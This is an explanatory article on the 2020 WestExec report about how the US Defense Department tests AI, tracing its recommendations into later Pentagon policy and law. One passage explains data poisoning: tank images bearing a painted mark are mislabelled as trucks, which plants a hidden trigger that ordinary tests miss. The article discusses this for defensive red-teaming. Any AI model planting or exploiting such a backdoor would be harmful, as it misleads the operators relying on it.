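# "Building Trust through Testing", the 2020 report by Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz, and its reception

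## What the report argued and where it came from

*Building Trust through Testing* is a policy report on how the US Department of Defense tests artificial intelligence. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz published it in October 2020 through WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that Flournoy co-founded. It covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which is all the work of finding out whether a system meets its specification and does its job in use. The department had built its testing around machines that behave as their designers wrote them to, but machine learning systems learn their behavior from example data. Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz argued that the department could not field these systems quickly or safely until it changed its testing.

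### How the department tests a conventional weapon

The department developed its procedures around hardware. A military service states its needs as requirements, usually numerical ones. For example, a radar must detect an aircraft of a given size at a given distance a given percentage of the time. A contractor builds the system to meet those requirements. Meanwhile, engineers from the contractor and the government's program office carry out developmental testing. They test parts and then whole prototypes on benches and ranges, look for faults, and compare the results with the technical requirements.

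In operational testing, which comes next, ordinary crews use the weapon under conditions as close to combat as a range allows, and testers who don't answer to the program judge whether a unit could do its mission with it. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees this stage and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Its reports inform decisions on production and fielding, according to slides posted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. By law, a service normally can't move a major program to full-rate production until initial operational testing is over.

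The arrangement is practical because engineers can use physics to predict performance between tested conditions. If a missile flies as intended at 10,000 feet and at 20,000, engineers who understand its aerodynamics can justify a claim about 15,000 without another test. The missile's design also stays the same until somebody modifies it.

Machine learning makes testing harder in two ways. Developers don't write rules for an image classifier to tell a tank from a truck. They show it thousands of labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the classifier labels most of them correctly. People use this technique when they can't write the rules down, so they will also struggle to write a complete set of requirements to test against. When better data arrives, developers retrain the model, so testers have a new model to test.

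The Department of Defense (2025) has since included much of this in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems. The guidebook describes drawing general conclusions from particular tests as a distinct difficulty. It advises programs to involve testers from the start of development, because a team that keeps refining a model has to keep evaluating it. It also recommends formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a system can and can't do) to complement physical trials.

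### The authors and their funder

Flournoy had been undersecretary for policy, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, from 2009 to 2012. Haines had been deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency and later President Obama's deputy national security advisor. Chefitz was a senior associate at WestExec who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. These details come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which hosted the launch.

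The report came out a month before the 2020 presidential election. The trade outlet FedScoop, in an article that CSET reposted, said the recommendations carried special weight because some people saw Flournoy as a frontrunner to run the Pentagon under Joe Biden. Biden chose Lloyd Austin, and Flournoy stayed outside government. Haines became Director of National Intelligence in January 2021 and served for the whole of Biden's term, but she led the intelligence agencies rather than the department whose testing the report was about.

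Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, funded the report as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) lists an award of $540,000 made in February 2020. The award was a contract rather than an ordinary grant, and it covered both producing and distributing the report. Open Philanthropy changed the amount in October and November 2020 and again in May 2021, so $540,000 may not be the sum first agreed.

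Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the report were a little different from the case the report made. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists it as an example of research and advocacy toward two goals. The first is more work on ways of gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning strong grounds for believing that a system will behave as intended. The second is wider awareness of how difficult such assurance is to gain. A funder worried about advanced AI might well be content if this difficulty slowed deployment, whereas Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz told the Pentagon that better testing would speed it up. The two positions are compatible, but they differ at one point in the argument.

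### From better tests to faster fielding

"Building Trust through Testing" begins with what the military stood to gain from AI. Its opening paragraphs, which WestExec Advisors posted on its site, predict quicker and better decisions on the battlefield, more accurate analysis of very large data sets, and network defense at machine speed. The report also includes more routine uses, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. It argues that the main obstacle was the Defense Department's inability to show that AI systems work. CSET's account of the launch lists three technical difficulties from the report: brittleness, the availability of data, and integration into complex systems. Flournoy added the adversary as a fourth during the discussion.

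Brittleness is the tendency of a machine learning system to fail when conditions differ, even slightly, from those of its training. It makes test results hard to generalize. Suppose a classifier labels vehicles correctly in all of 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the probability of that result would be (1 − *p*) to the power 300, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 1%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under about 1%. But the calculation assumes that conditions in the field will match those in the trials. If the trials took place in a desert and the unit deploys in snow, the 300 successes put no limit on the error rate there, and engineers have no equivalent of aerodynamics for predicting performance in snow from results in the desert.

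The obvious remedy is to test in more conditions, but scarce data makes this difficult. Armed forces have few pictures of an opponent's newest vehicle, and fewer still in bad weather or under camouflage. A rare image used in training can't also be used for testing, because a model can do well on pictures it has already seen without having learned anything general.

A good test result for an AI component is less informative than one for a mechanical part because of how the component is integrated with other parts. A classifier may pass its own test and then feed its guesses to tracking software that treats a guess made with 60% confidence as a firm identification. The software then passes that identification to a display that a tired operator reads in two seconds. Testing the classifier alone won't reveal this fault, because it lies in the connections between the parts.

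At the launch, Flournoy said that "the adversary gets a vote." Someone who can tamper with training data can plant a weakness in a model, a practice known as data poisoning. For example, an opponent could add pictures of tanks with a certain painted mark, all labeled as trucks. The model could then mistake marked tanks for trucks, yet still perform well on ordinary test pictures because none of them has the mark. Flournoy's answer was red-teaming, in which the department pays people to attack its own systems and find such weaknesses before an adversary does.

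The report then argues that commanders will not trust a system without good evidence about it, and that a system nobody trusts is useless, however good it may be. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020), published the same month, raised the same concern that operators who distrust a decision aid will be reluctant to follow its recommendations. Their caution is reasonable, because the department's ethical principles for AI leave humans responsible for the outcome. But the article was about gaps in research on trust between people and machines, which more test data wouldn't necessarily fill. Users may also want a different kind of evidence than proof that a system meets its specification. In a 2023 study of air force testing, a National Academies committee expected end users to judge an AI capability against how the same system performed before it had AI.

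The argument's final step, from trust to speed, needs the most support. Better testing speeds up fielding only if it saves more time elsewhere than it takes, which depends on what was delaying the system. If a reliable classifier is going unused because no commander will vouch for it, good test results will get it fielded. If the classifier is bad, good tests will delay or stop its fielding, which makes the process safer but slower. If the delay comes from a slow purchasing process, test results of any quality won't change much.

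*Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025), which recommends simulated networks as proving grounds, gives the report some support by attributing the department's slow adoption of AI to a lack of agile test environments. But the paper asserts this in support of its own recommendation, and the delay it describes comes from a shortage of facilities, not a lack of trust. More facilities would speed up a program waiting its turn for one, whether or not commanders trusted AI any more than before. The department also kept looking for ways to save time in testing itself. Under the terms of reference for its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had to look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient.

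An article in War on the Rocks makes the opposite case. It describes what would follow if the military aimed for AI that resists poisoning and other tampering. Money would go into verification pipelines and formal laboratory tests, and if technical assurance then proved elusive, the result would be "massive investments into systems that can never be fully fielded." This is only a forecast, but it shows that the 2020 argument depends on testers being able to obtain the evidence that commanders want. Open Philanthropy wanted more people to appreciate how hard high assurance is, and the harder it is, the riskier it is to promise the Pentagon faster fielding. The claim that better testing speeds up fielding is most convincing for sound systems that were held back by doubt or a shortage of test capacity.

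### The recommendations

The executive summary reached professional testers two months later as the feature column in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association. The editor's introduction, in ITEA's *T&E for Cybersecurity and Readiness* (2020), puts the number of recommendations at eleven. The accounts of the launch by CSET and FedScoop set out four of the proposals:

- The department should establish a coordinating body for TEVV within the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that sets policy across the services.
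- It should develop a tailored, risk-based framework for the testing and safety of machine learning, including deep learning, the branch that uses many-layered neural networks.
- It should invest in priority research areas together with industry and academia.
- Congress should grant new budgetary authority for buying AI testing tools, studies and related items from the private sector.

FedScoop described the coordinating body as a cross-functional team, with people from several services and offices working on one problem under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The team would mostly research testing, but it would also assess particular models. The department has since made the Chief Digital and AI Office, created in 2022, responsible for much of its guidance on testing AI.

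The report proposed a risk-based framework, which would tie the amount of testing to the harm that a failure could do. Its list of uses shows why. A program that wrongly predicts a worn bearing wastes a mechanic's afternoon, while an error in a system that advises on targets can kill the wrong people, so a single standard would be far too strict for the first or dangerously lax for the second. Flournoy told the launch audience that "you really can't have a one-size-fits-all approach." This proposal also does more than the others to deliver the promised speed, since low-risk systems would need less testing. Some of what such a framework would contain now exists, but outside the core rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the department's software purchasing rules against scenarios and found that the AI-specific content, such as metrics and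 ways of describing the conditions a system can handle, came from supplementary guidance.

The budget proposal, which seems minor beside these, addresses a practical problem. Congress appropriates defense money in separate categories for research, procurement and operations, and each expires on its own schedule. A testing tool that a program needs both during development and after fielding does not fit neatly into any of them. FedScoop reported that the authors thought current regulations did not give the department the flexibility it needed.

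Chefitz also urged the department to borrow from private companies, which use modeling and simulation heavily and have standards for safety-critical systems. She wanted it to learn from their failures too, such as incidents with self-driving vehicles. This approach has limits because the department's systems are more complex, more consequential and more regulated than commercial ones, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of the National Academies' air force study.

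### The launch panel

CSET held the launch online on October 6, 2020, the day after publication. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, moderated, and two specialists joined the authors. Jane Pinelis, a statistician, led testing at the Joint AI Center, or JAIC, then the Defense Department's central AI office. She had previously run testing for Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to intelligence. Ashley Llorens ran the Intelligent Systems Center at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

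Pinelis reported a fear inside the department that testing could become a "bottleneck" to progress in AI. Colleagues expected more testing to delay fielding, whereas *Building Trust through Testing* presented it as a way to build trust. Flournoy and others on the panel took the worry seriously. According to FedScoop, they said the United States could lose its technical advantage if it failed to balance thorough testing against speed. Pinelis was not arguing for less testing. NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report* records her warning at a workshop that AI brings new ways of failing and depends on the quality of its training data. She also said there that it would be a challenge to deploy systems quickly without performance guarantees. At the launch, she added that testers have to consider how users might behave.

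Llorens said that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely, even on a test range, a practical problem that people arguing for speed tend to overlook. In a September guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) identifies the lack of continuous control by a human operator as a key difficulty. A test pilot can pull out of a maneuver that is going wrong, but without a pilot, the range crew needs another way to stop the vehicle, one that works even when the software being tested fails. Somebody must design and check that failsafe before the first useful trial can begin. Llorens thought recent technical advances were making such tests more feasible, and added that "it's not magic."

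Haines closed on the same tension, saying that the department would have to meet high standards and that the question was whether it could do so in a way that "promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it." "Building Trust through Testing" had already argued that it could. To her credit, she presented this to the audience as an open question, because nothing the panel had heard that afternoon settled it.

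### A diagnosis already in circulation

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018, was reaching similar conclusions. It published a set of recommended practices in July 2020, three months before the WestExec report. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) is an updated version of that document. Its recommendations run from a system's initial design through testing to maintenance, and its definition of "fielding" includes monitoring and upkeep as well as deployment, so checks continue after the handover. One of its five parts covers system performance, and another covers people and AI working as teams. The same ideas contributed to a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems in the commission's final report. That phrase is close in meaning to the trust that Flournoy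 and her co-authors wanted testing to earn.

The two documents differ in emphasis. Horvitz and colleagues wrote for all the national security agencies and put law and democratic values first. Their opening example is a JAIC model for spotting service members close to losing their eligibility to serve, and the danger they discuss is unfair treatment. Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz wrote about one department's testing apparatus and proposed changes to its organization and budget. The two groups largely agree that AI needs evaluation throughout its life and that confidence in it must be justified.

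The dates don't show that either group borrowed from the other. WestExec's contract dates from February 2020, so the authors had probably started work before the commission's July document appeared. The two circles did overlap, since Jason Matheny, who sat on the commission and worked on its ethics recommendations, also directed CSET, which hosted the launch.

The department's own testers had also reached similar conclusions. In May 2020 the JAIC said that its test team aimed to ensure that warfighters could trust the systems they were given, and that the team tested every AI product at the level of the algorithm, the system and its operational use. Pinelis led that work, and some JAIC officials gave interviews for the WestExec report. A later Pentagon policy that resembles the report could therefore have come from the commission, which delivered its final recommendations to Congress and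 the executive branch in March 2021, or from the same officials whom Flournoy and her co-authors had consulted.

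## The proposal for one body to coordinate AI testing

In October 2020 no single office ran the Pentagon's testing of AI. The army, navy and air force had their own ranges and testers. The research and engineering office oversaw developmental testing, the operational test office oversaw operational testing, and the Joint AI Center tested its own products. Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz proposed a cross-functional team to coordinate all this work.

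### What the team was for

Separate testers are less of a problem for conventional weapons, because a torpedo and a tank need different tests anyway. Machine learning systems share more of their faults. If the army and the air force each buy software that picks out vehicles in aerial images, both have to find out how well it works with snow and camouflage, and whether anyone has tampered with its training data. Working alone, they may pay for the same research twice and measure accuracy differently, so that neither can use the other's results. A joint team could do the research once and agree on how to measure accuracy.

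According to a FedScoop article reposted by CSET, the team would be under the Deputy Secretary's office. This mattered because the team would need the services to cooperate. The Deputy Secretary outranks the civilian heads of the services and the under secretaries, and so can settle disputes between them. An official who works for one under secretary has to persuade the others.

Flournoy rejected a single standard because systems differ so much in the harm a failure could do. Another argument against one is the number of trials a strict standard requires. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the department chose the stricter limit for targeting software and applied it to every system, a program that predicts worn bearings would need ten times as many trials for very little gain in safety.

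Risk also depends on how people use a model. The same language model can draft a training schedule or summarize intelligence for a strike. Whoever decides how much testing it needs must therefore understand the mission as well as the software, which is a good reason to include people from the services. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Joint AI Center, described a similar split in expertise in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI, but that nobody in the world was better at testing in general than the military services.

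### From the Joint AI Center to its successor

The Joint AI Center already had the beginnings of such a team. In August 2020 Pinelis said her testing group's work was growing along with the center. According to MeriTalk's *JAIC TE&A chief says GSA CoE helping with repeatable testing tech*, she credited the General Services Administration, a federal agency that supports other agencies, with helping develop automated and repeatable tests. The JAIC had set up the group to assist the rest of the department, and it was also drafting testing requirements for AI. But the group did not direct other testers, and the military services kept their own test organizations.

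The department closed the center in 2022 and replaced it with the Chief Digital and AI Office, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The new office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, as Flournoy and her co-authors had wanted their team to do. It also worked from a similar argument. The department's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, said that trust would overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption.

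The office had much less authority over the services' own testers than its position might suggest. Under the 2022 plan, it writes policy and guidance for the whole department, and the services and agencies carry them out with people and money they have to find themselves. The plan covers more than testing, but it gives a fair idea of how the department divides the work. Four years later, GAO was still recommending that the office define such basics as roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where it discusses Responsible AI problems with the rest of the department. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that by February 2026 the office had filled three of the ten posts authorized for overseeing responsible use. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month.

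In August 2025 the department moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so it no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Some analysts thought the move could signal less attention to AI and create "new bureaucratic barriers" to fielding it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. By January 2026, DefenseScoop reported, the same under secretary was also in charge of the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the department's test ranges. Having one boss for the AI office and the ranges was an advantage for testing, but neither the services' testers nor the operational test office worked for him.

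### The cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there, and that these affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He also ended the office's contractor support and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

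Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a staff of 94, including 82 civilians. The authorized civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter from members of the House and Senate armed services committees that gives a starting figure of 126, citing the same GAO audit. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilians. The letter doesn't mention that the office then regained some posts, mostly for space and cyber work.

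Removing 59 civilian posts could produce only a small part of a $300 million saving, so most of the money must have come from contracts and other spending. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the office's test data under one of these contracts. When the work stopped, the remaining staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. Staff told GAO they had to take on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

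The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The lawmakers blamed the reorganization, but the auditors wrote that several factors had contributed. The lawmakers also objected that the department had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website and had produced no analysis to justify the cuts.

Some critics of the cuts also wanted the office to change. In the trade article *Test subject*, former officials wanted it to share data more freely between stages of testing and to help programs more before grading them. Nickolas Guertin, its director from 2021 to 2023, said that operational testers had needed to start planning for weapons that change over time. But Missy Cummings, a former navy fighter pilot, said in the same article that the answer "is not getting rid of most of the people." Her objection is strongest for AI, because somebody has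 to evaluate each new version of a model. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared losing the office's independent oversight.

### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Hegseth made the general case for speed in an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, when the government was also calling the Department of Defense the Department of War. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He didn't define alignment, a term AI researchers use to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the things that can become "blockers", along with contracting and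 hiring. The memorandum gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.

He starts from the claim that military AI is a race and will remain one. Commercial models get smarter and more robust so quickly that troops shouldn't have to work with one that is months old. The department should give operators new systems, collect their feedback within days, and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Small teams that compete on measured results will do better than a central plan. On this view, delay also endangers the force. In a January speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, Hegseth called barriers in testing and other areas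 "operational risks".

It is hard to dispute that a year of testing is too long for a model that goes out of date within months. When a program drafts memos, its users will notice most of the mistakes, and developers can fix them in the next version. The argument is much weaker where users can't see the errors or can't undo them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used a commercial language model, through the Maven targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of that year's campaign against Iran. Analysts working at that pace have little time to check each target, and a software update can't undo a strike on the wrong building.

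Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they argue that the department's capacity to evaluate AI hasn't kept up. The department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight in May 2026, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but gave no office the job and directed no money to it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that operators will learn to distrust a model if nobody has established how it fails, and will then work around it. This is very close to the WestExec argument, but they use it to criticize a policy that treats speed as the goal. The department had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its leading AI projects, which suggests that testing rules weren't the only thing slowing it down.

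In the memorandum, Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast the leading projects deploy AI and to rank many others by speed and impact. This was an awkward addition to the office's work, because three weeks earlier Congress had put its head in charge of deciding how the department should assess AI models.

### Section 1533

Congress required such a body in Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* (Maher, 2025) reported that a version was in the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill that July. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires the Secretary to establish a cross-functional team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer. Its members come from the services,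 the combatant commands (which run military operations), the Joint Staff, and the technology and purchasing offices. The operational test office isn't on the list, though the Secretary may add it.

The team has to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must contain performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, compliance with ethical principles, and methods and time periods for checking that models are still valid. It must also let the department reuse assessments by other federal agencies, which should save some duplicated work. The team has to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. The timetable is as follows:

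- **June 1, 2026:** the Secretary establishes the team.
- **January 1, 2027:** the Secretary names organizations to lead on particular kinds of AI application.
- **June 1, 2027:** the team finishes the framework.
- **January 1, 2028:** the department finishes assessing its major AI systems.
- **December 31, 2030:** the team ends, and an office that the Secretary has already chosen takes over its duties.

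This schedule is too slow for Hegseth's 30-day rule. The framework isn't due until almost 17 months after his memorandum, and the department could deploy several generations of commercial models in that time. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive Section 1533, because it is a statute, but the section contains little to comply with until the framework exists.

The definition of a major system also leaves a gap by excluding systems with few users. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, affect an important information system, and support military operations or other departmental work. A targeting aid used by 40 specialists would not qualify, even though a scheduling tool with thousands of users could. The framework could still assign the targeting aid a high level of testing, but the 2028 deadline wouldn't apply to it.

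There seems to be no public confirmation that the Secretary established the team by June 2026. The law requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of each step, but such briefings often stay private, so the team may exist without an announcement.

Members of Congress have since proposed further changes. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, as the House prepared for fiscal 2027, would have the Chief Digital and AI Officer lead the department's work on bringing AI into operational use. It would also add preparation for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Filing an amendment doesn't guarantee it a vote. A separate bipartisan Senate bill, covered in October by Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, deals with commercial frontier models already in use.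 The Secretary would have to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Suppliers' reports could help an assessment team, because the department doesn't build these models and can't easily see how their developers trained them.

### How close the law comes to the proposal

| | 2020 proposal | Section 1533 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Cross-functional team | Cross-functional team |
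| Place in the department | Under the Deputy Secretary's office | Under the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who now works for an under secretary |
| Main work | Research on testing, with some assessment of particular models | A standard framework and rules for governing AI models |
| Risk | A tailored, risk-based framework | Levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use |
| Money | New budget authority for buying test tools and studies | No funding or budget authority |

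The law and the 2020 proposal are closest on risk and on the form of the team. The law is stronger in setting deadlines and requiring the department to assess its major systems, but weaker on the team's rank and funding. The team's head works for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office is also one of the team's members, and will have to persuade services that outrank both the head and the Under Secretary. The law also includes little on research, which would have been most of the team's work under the 2020 proposal. Research is still needed because a framework can require a test for poisoned data before a good one exists.

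Neither Section 1533 nor the January 2026 memorandum mentions the report, and no other official document seems to credit it for any of this. The report may still have had influence, since statutes rarely cite the policy papers behind them, but the resemblance doesn't prove that it did. Cross-functional teams were already familiar at the Pentagon. Congress had passed general rules for them in the fiscal 2017 act, and CSET's 2020 launch page, *Building Trust Through Testing*, gives Project Maven's formal name as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Scaling tests to risk had also become common by 2025. According to Lawfare, the act containing Section 1533 tells the intelligence agencies to set their own risk-based testing standards. The law had other supporters by then, including the advocacy group ARI, which listed it in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*.

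## The proposals for continuous testing and shared facilities

Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz also asked the department to test systems continuously, from design through their years in use, with facilities and tools that the services would share. They wanted more adversarial testing, research on test methods with industry and universities, and new budget authority to buy test tools. According to CSET's *Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence*, Flournoy wanted the intelligence agencies to pay for red-teaming too.

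The proposals for continuous testing and shared facilities depend on each other because testing throughout a system's life is expensive. A military service can book a test range for a few weeks to test a model once, but to retest it after every update, the service needs tools that are ready to run, preferably ones that another organization has already paid to build.

### How many trials are enough

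Military testers have argued for decades about how much testing a system needs. In *How Much Testing is Enough?*, Wojton, Avery and Simpson looked back at a three-day symposium that two professional societies held on the question in 1994, and described the question as persistent 25 years later.

If trials are independent and each ends in success or failure, the number needed can be calculated exactly. Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, which is rounded to 300, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability at the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, the 99% claim requires 473 trials.

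An update weakens this evidence even if it improves the model overall. A retrained classifier may be better at recognizing trucks in snow but worse at recognizing tanks in shade. Strictly speaking, the 299 successes are evidence only about the old version. A program that released a new model every month and proved 99% reliability from scratch each time would need 3,588 trials a year. On a range that can run four live trials a day, the trials for one release would take 75 days, and the program would release two newer versions before they finished.

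A change of surroundings also makes earlier test results less relevant, even if the software stays the same. If 30 of the 299 trials took place in snow and the unit then moves to the Arctic, only those 30 are directly relevant, and 30 successes support a claim of only about 90% reliability.

Testers usually keep a set of old tests and rerun it after each change, which engineers call regression testing. Horvitz and colleagues pointed out that machine learning makes this harder, because the training data shape a model as much as its code does. Developers therefore have to track versions of both. Horvitz and colleagues also asked for common testbeds and test ranges, much as the WestExec report did.

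The department's usual sequence of tests suited this work poorly. *T&E as a Continuum* (2023) describes it as a largely serial process that gathers limited information from a few expensive events. Developmental and operational testers need separate evaluation plans, and the process does not explicitly allow for systems that keep changing after fielding.

### Cheaper tests and the question of realism

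Simulation makes repeated testing affordable. A computer might run 2,995 simulated trials overnight, with no fuel, test range or crew, and run them again the next night on a new version. But these trials measure reliability only in the simulator. If one real encounter in 200 involves a type of camouflage that the simulator's designers left out, and the model fails every time, its real reliability can't be higher than 99.5%, and a million simulated trials wouldn't reveal the problem.

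The Defense Science Board (2024), in a report on digital engineering, accepted that computer models can reduce physical testing, which can be slow, dangerous or revealing to an adversary. It also concluded that models can't replace real-world tests of complex phenomena, and that they require upfront investment and give hackers more points to attack. Live trials are still needed, partly to check the simulator. A program could repeat 50 of its simulated trials on a test range and compare the results. If they matched, the program would be justified in relying more on the simulator, at least in similar conditions.

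Automated tests also become less reliable with reuse. If developers see which pictures their model got wrong and adjust it until it gets them right, a rising score may show only that the model has learned the test. Continuous testing makes this worse because developers see the results so often.

### What the rules require

The department has since published a lot about repeated testing, but only some of it is binding. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), one of the department's technical information centers, instructions and manuals set out what a program must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it.

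Directive 3000.09 is binding and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the services to test any changes to a weapon after its initial operational testing, and to arrange monitoring that identifies when a change in the design or operational environment calls for more tests. Autonomous weapons that were subject to senior review need a new one, before formal development and again before fielding, if their algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

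This is close to what the WestExec report proposed for weapons, but the idea predates the report. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required rigorous verification and realistic testing, in almost the same words, and called for regression tests after later software changes.

Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the 2023 directive softened the testing requirement. Testing once had to "ensure" that these weapons would work as intended, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee this, but deciding what counts as sufficient is difficult. The directive doesn't set a figure such as 99%. It has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

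The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), deals with continuous testing more directly. Operational testing of AI "must keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and continue into operations and sustainment. To address the problem of worn-out tests, the manual requires testers to have an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' sets and that the developers never see. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and the manual suggests enlarging it over time.

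The manual's great weakness is its narrow scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It was reasonable not to prescribe methods that didn't exist yet, but the exclusion means that the manual, as issued in December 2024, doesn't apply to the commercial language models that Hegseth later wanted the armed forces to have within 30 days of release. The office that wrote the manual also lost more than half its civilian staff in 2025.

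### Guidance, tools and money

Most of the other steps taken on these proposals offer advice or help. In 2024 the Chief Digital and AI Office published frameworks for testing AI, including one for when developers integrate a model into a larger system. The Department of Defense's developmental testing guidebooks from February and September 2025 also give advice. In its separate report on test and evaluation, the Defense Science Board (2024) made one recommendation on continuous testing, which it presented as a way to improve system performance.

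None of this obliges a service to change its own rules. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the army, navy and air force each revise their weapon testing policies to require iterative testing, including the use of digital twins (computer models of particular systems). Professional testers had largely accepted the idea by then. The program for a 2026 ITEA forum included a panel, led by the operational test office's technical director, on how testing was moving away from being a "final gate."

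It is hard to credit the WestExec report with spreading the idea of continuous testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls for continuous testing of air force AI, but the source it quotes is the National Security Commission on AI, which wanted testing to continue through deployment and maintenance and to include monitoring of systems as they run.

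The department responded more practically to the request for shared tools. Its Chief Digital and AI Office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which develops common software for testing models, mainly ones that classify images or detect objects in them. The department also set up a blanket purchase agreement, through which its offices can order AI testing tools and services from companies it has already vetted. The agreement makes ordering quicker, but buyers still have to find money in the right funding category, a restriction that Flournoy and her co-authors had asked Congress to loosen.

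The proposal for joint research also has a clear counterpart in the work of university researchers through the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025). They have studied how the department should test AI and systems that keep evolving, and how it could use AI to do some of the testing.

Congress dealt with facilities in Section 1534 of the fiscal 2026 defense act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a task force that will develop and deploy AI "sandboxes," which are isolated and controlled computing environments, and write standard requirements for them across the department. The sandboxes' stated purpose is experimentation, training and development. They are also useful for testing models where failures do no harm, but the section is not primarily about testing, and a computing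 environment can't replace a physical range for testing vehicles.

Cyber forces already practice in a similar facility, the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, which is a network of simulated systems. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* proposes testing AI there. Offices could approve systems faster by sharing the results. According to the paper, such arenas would fill only part of the gap in test facilities.

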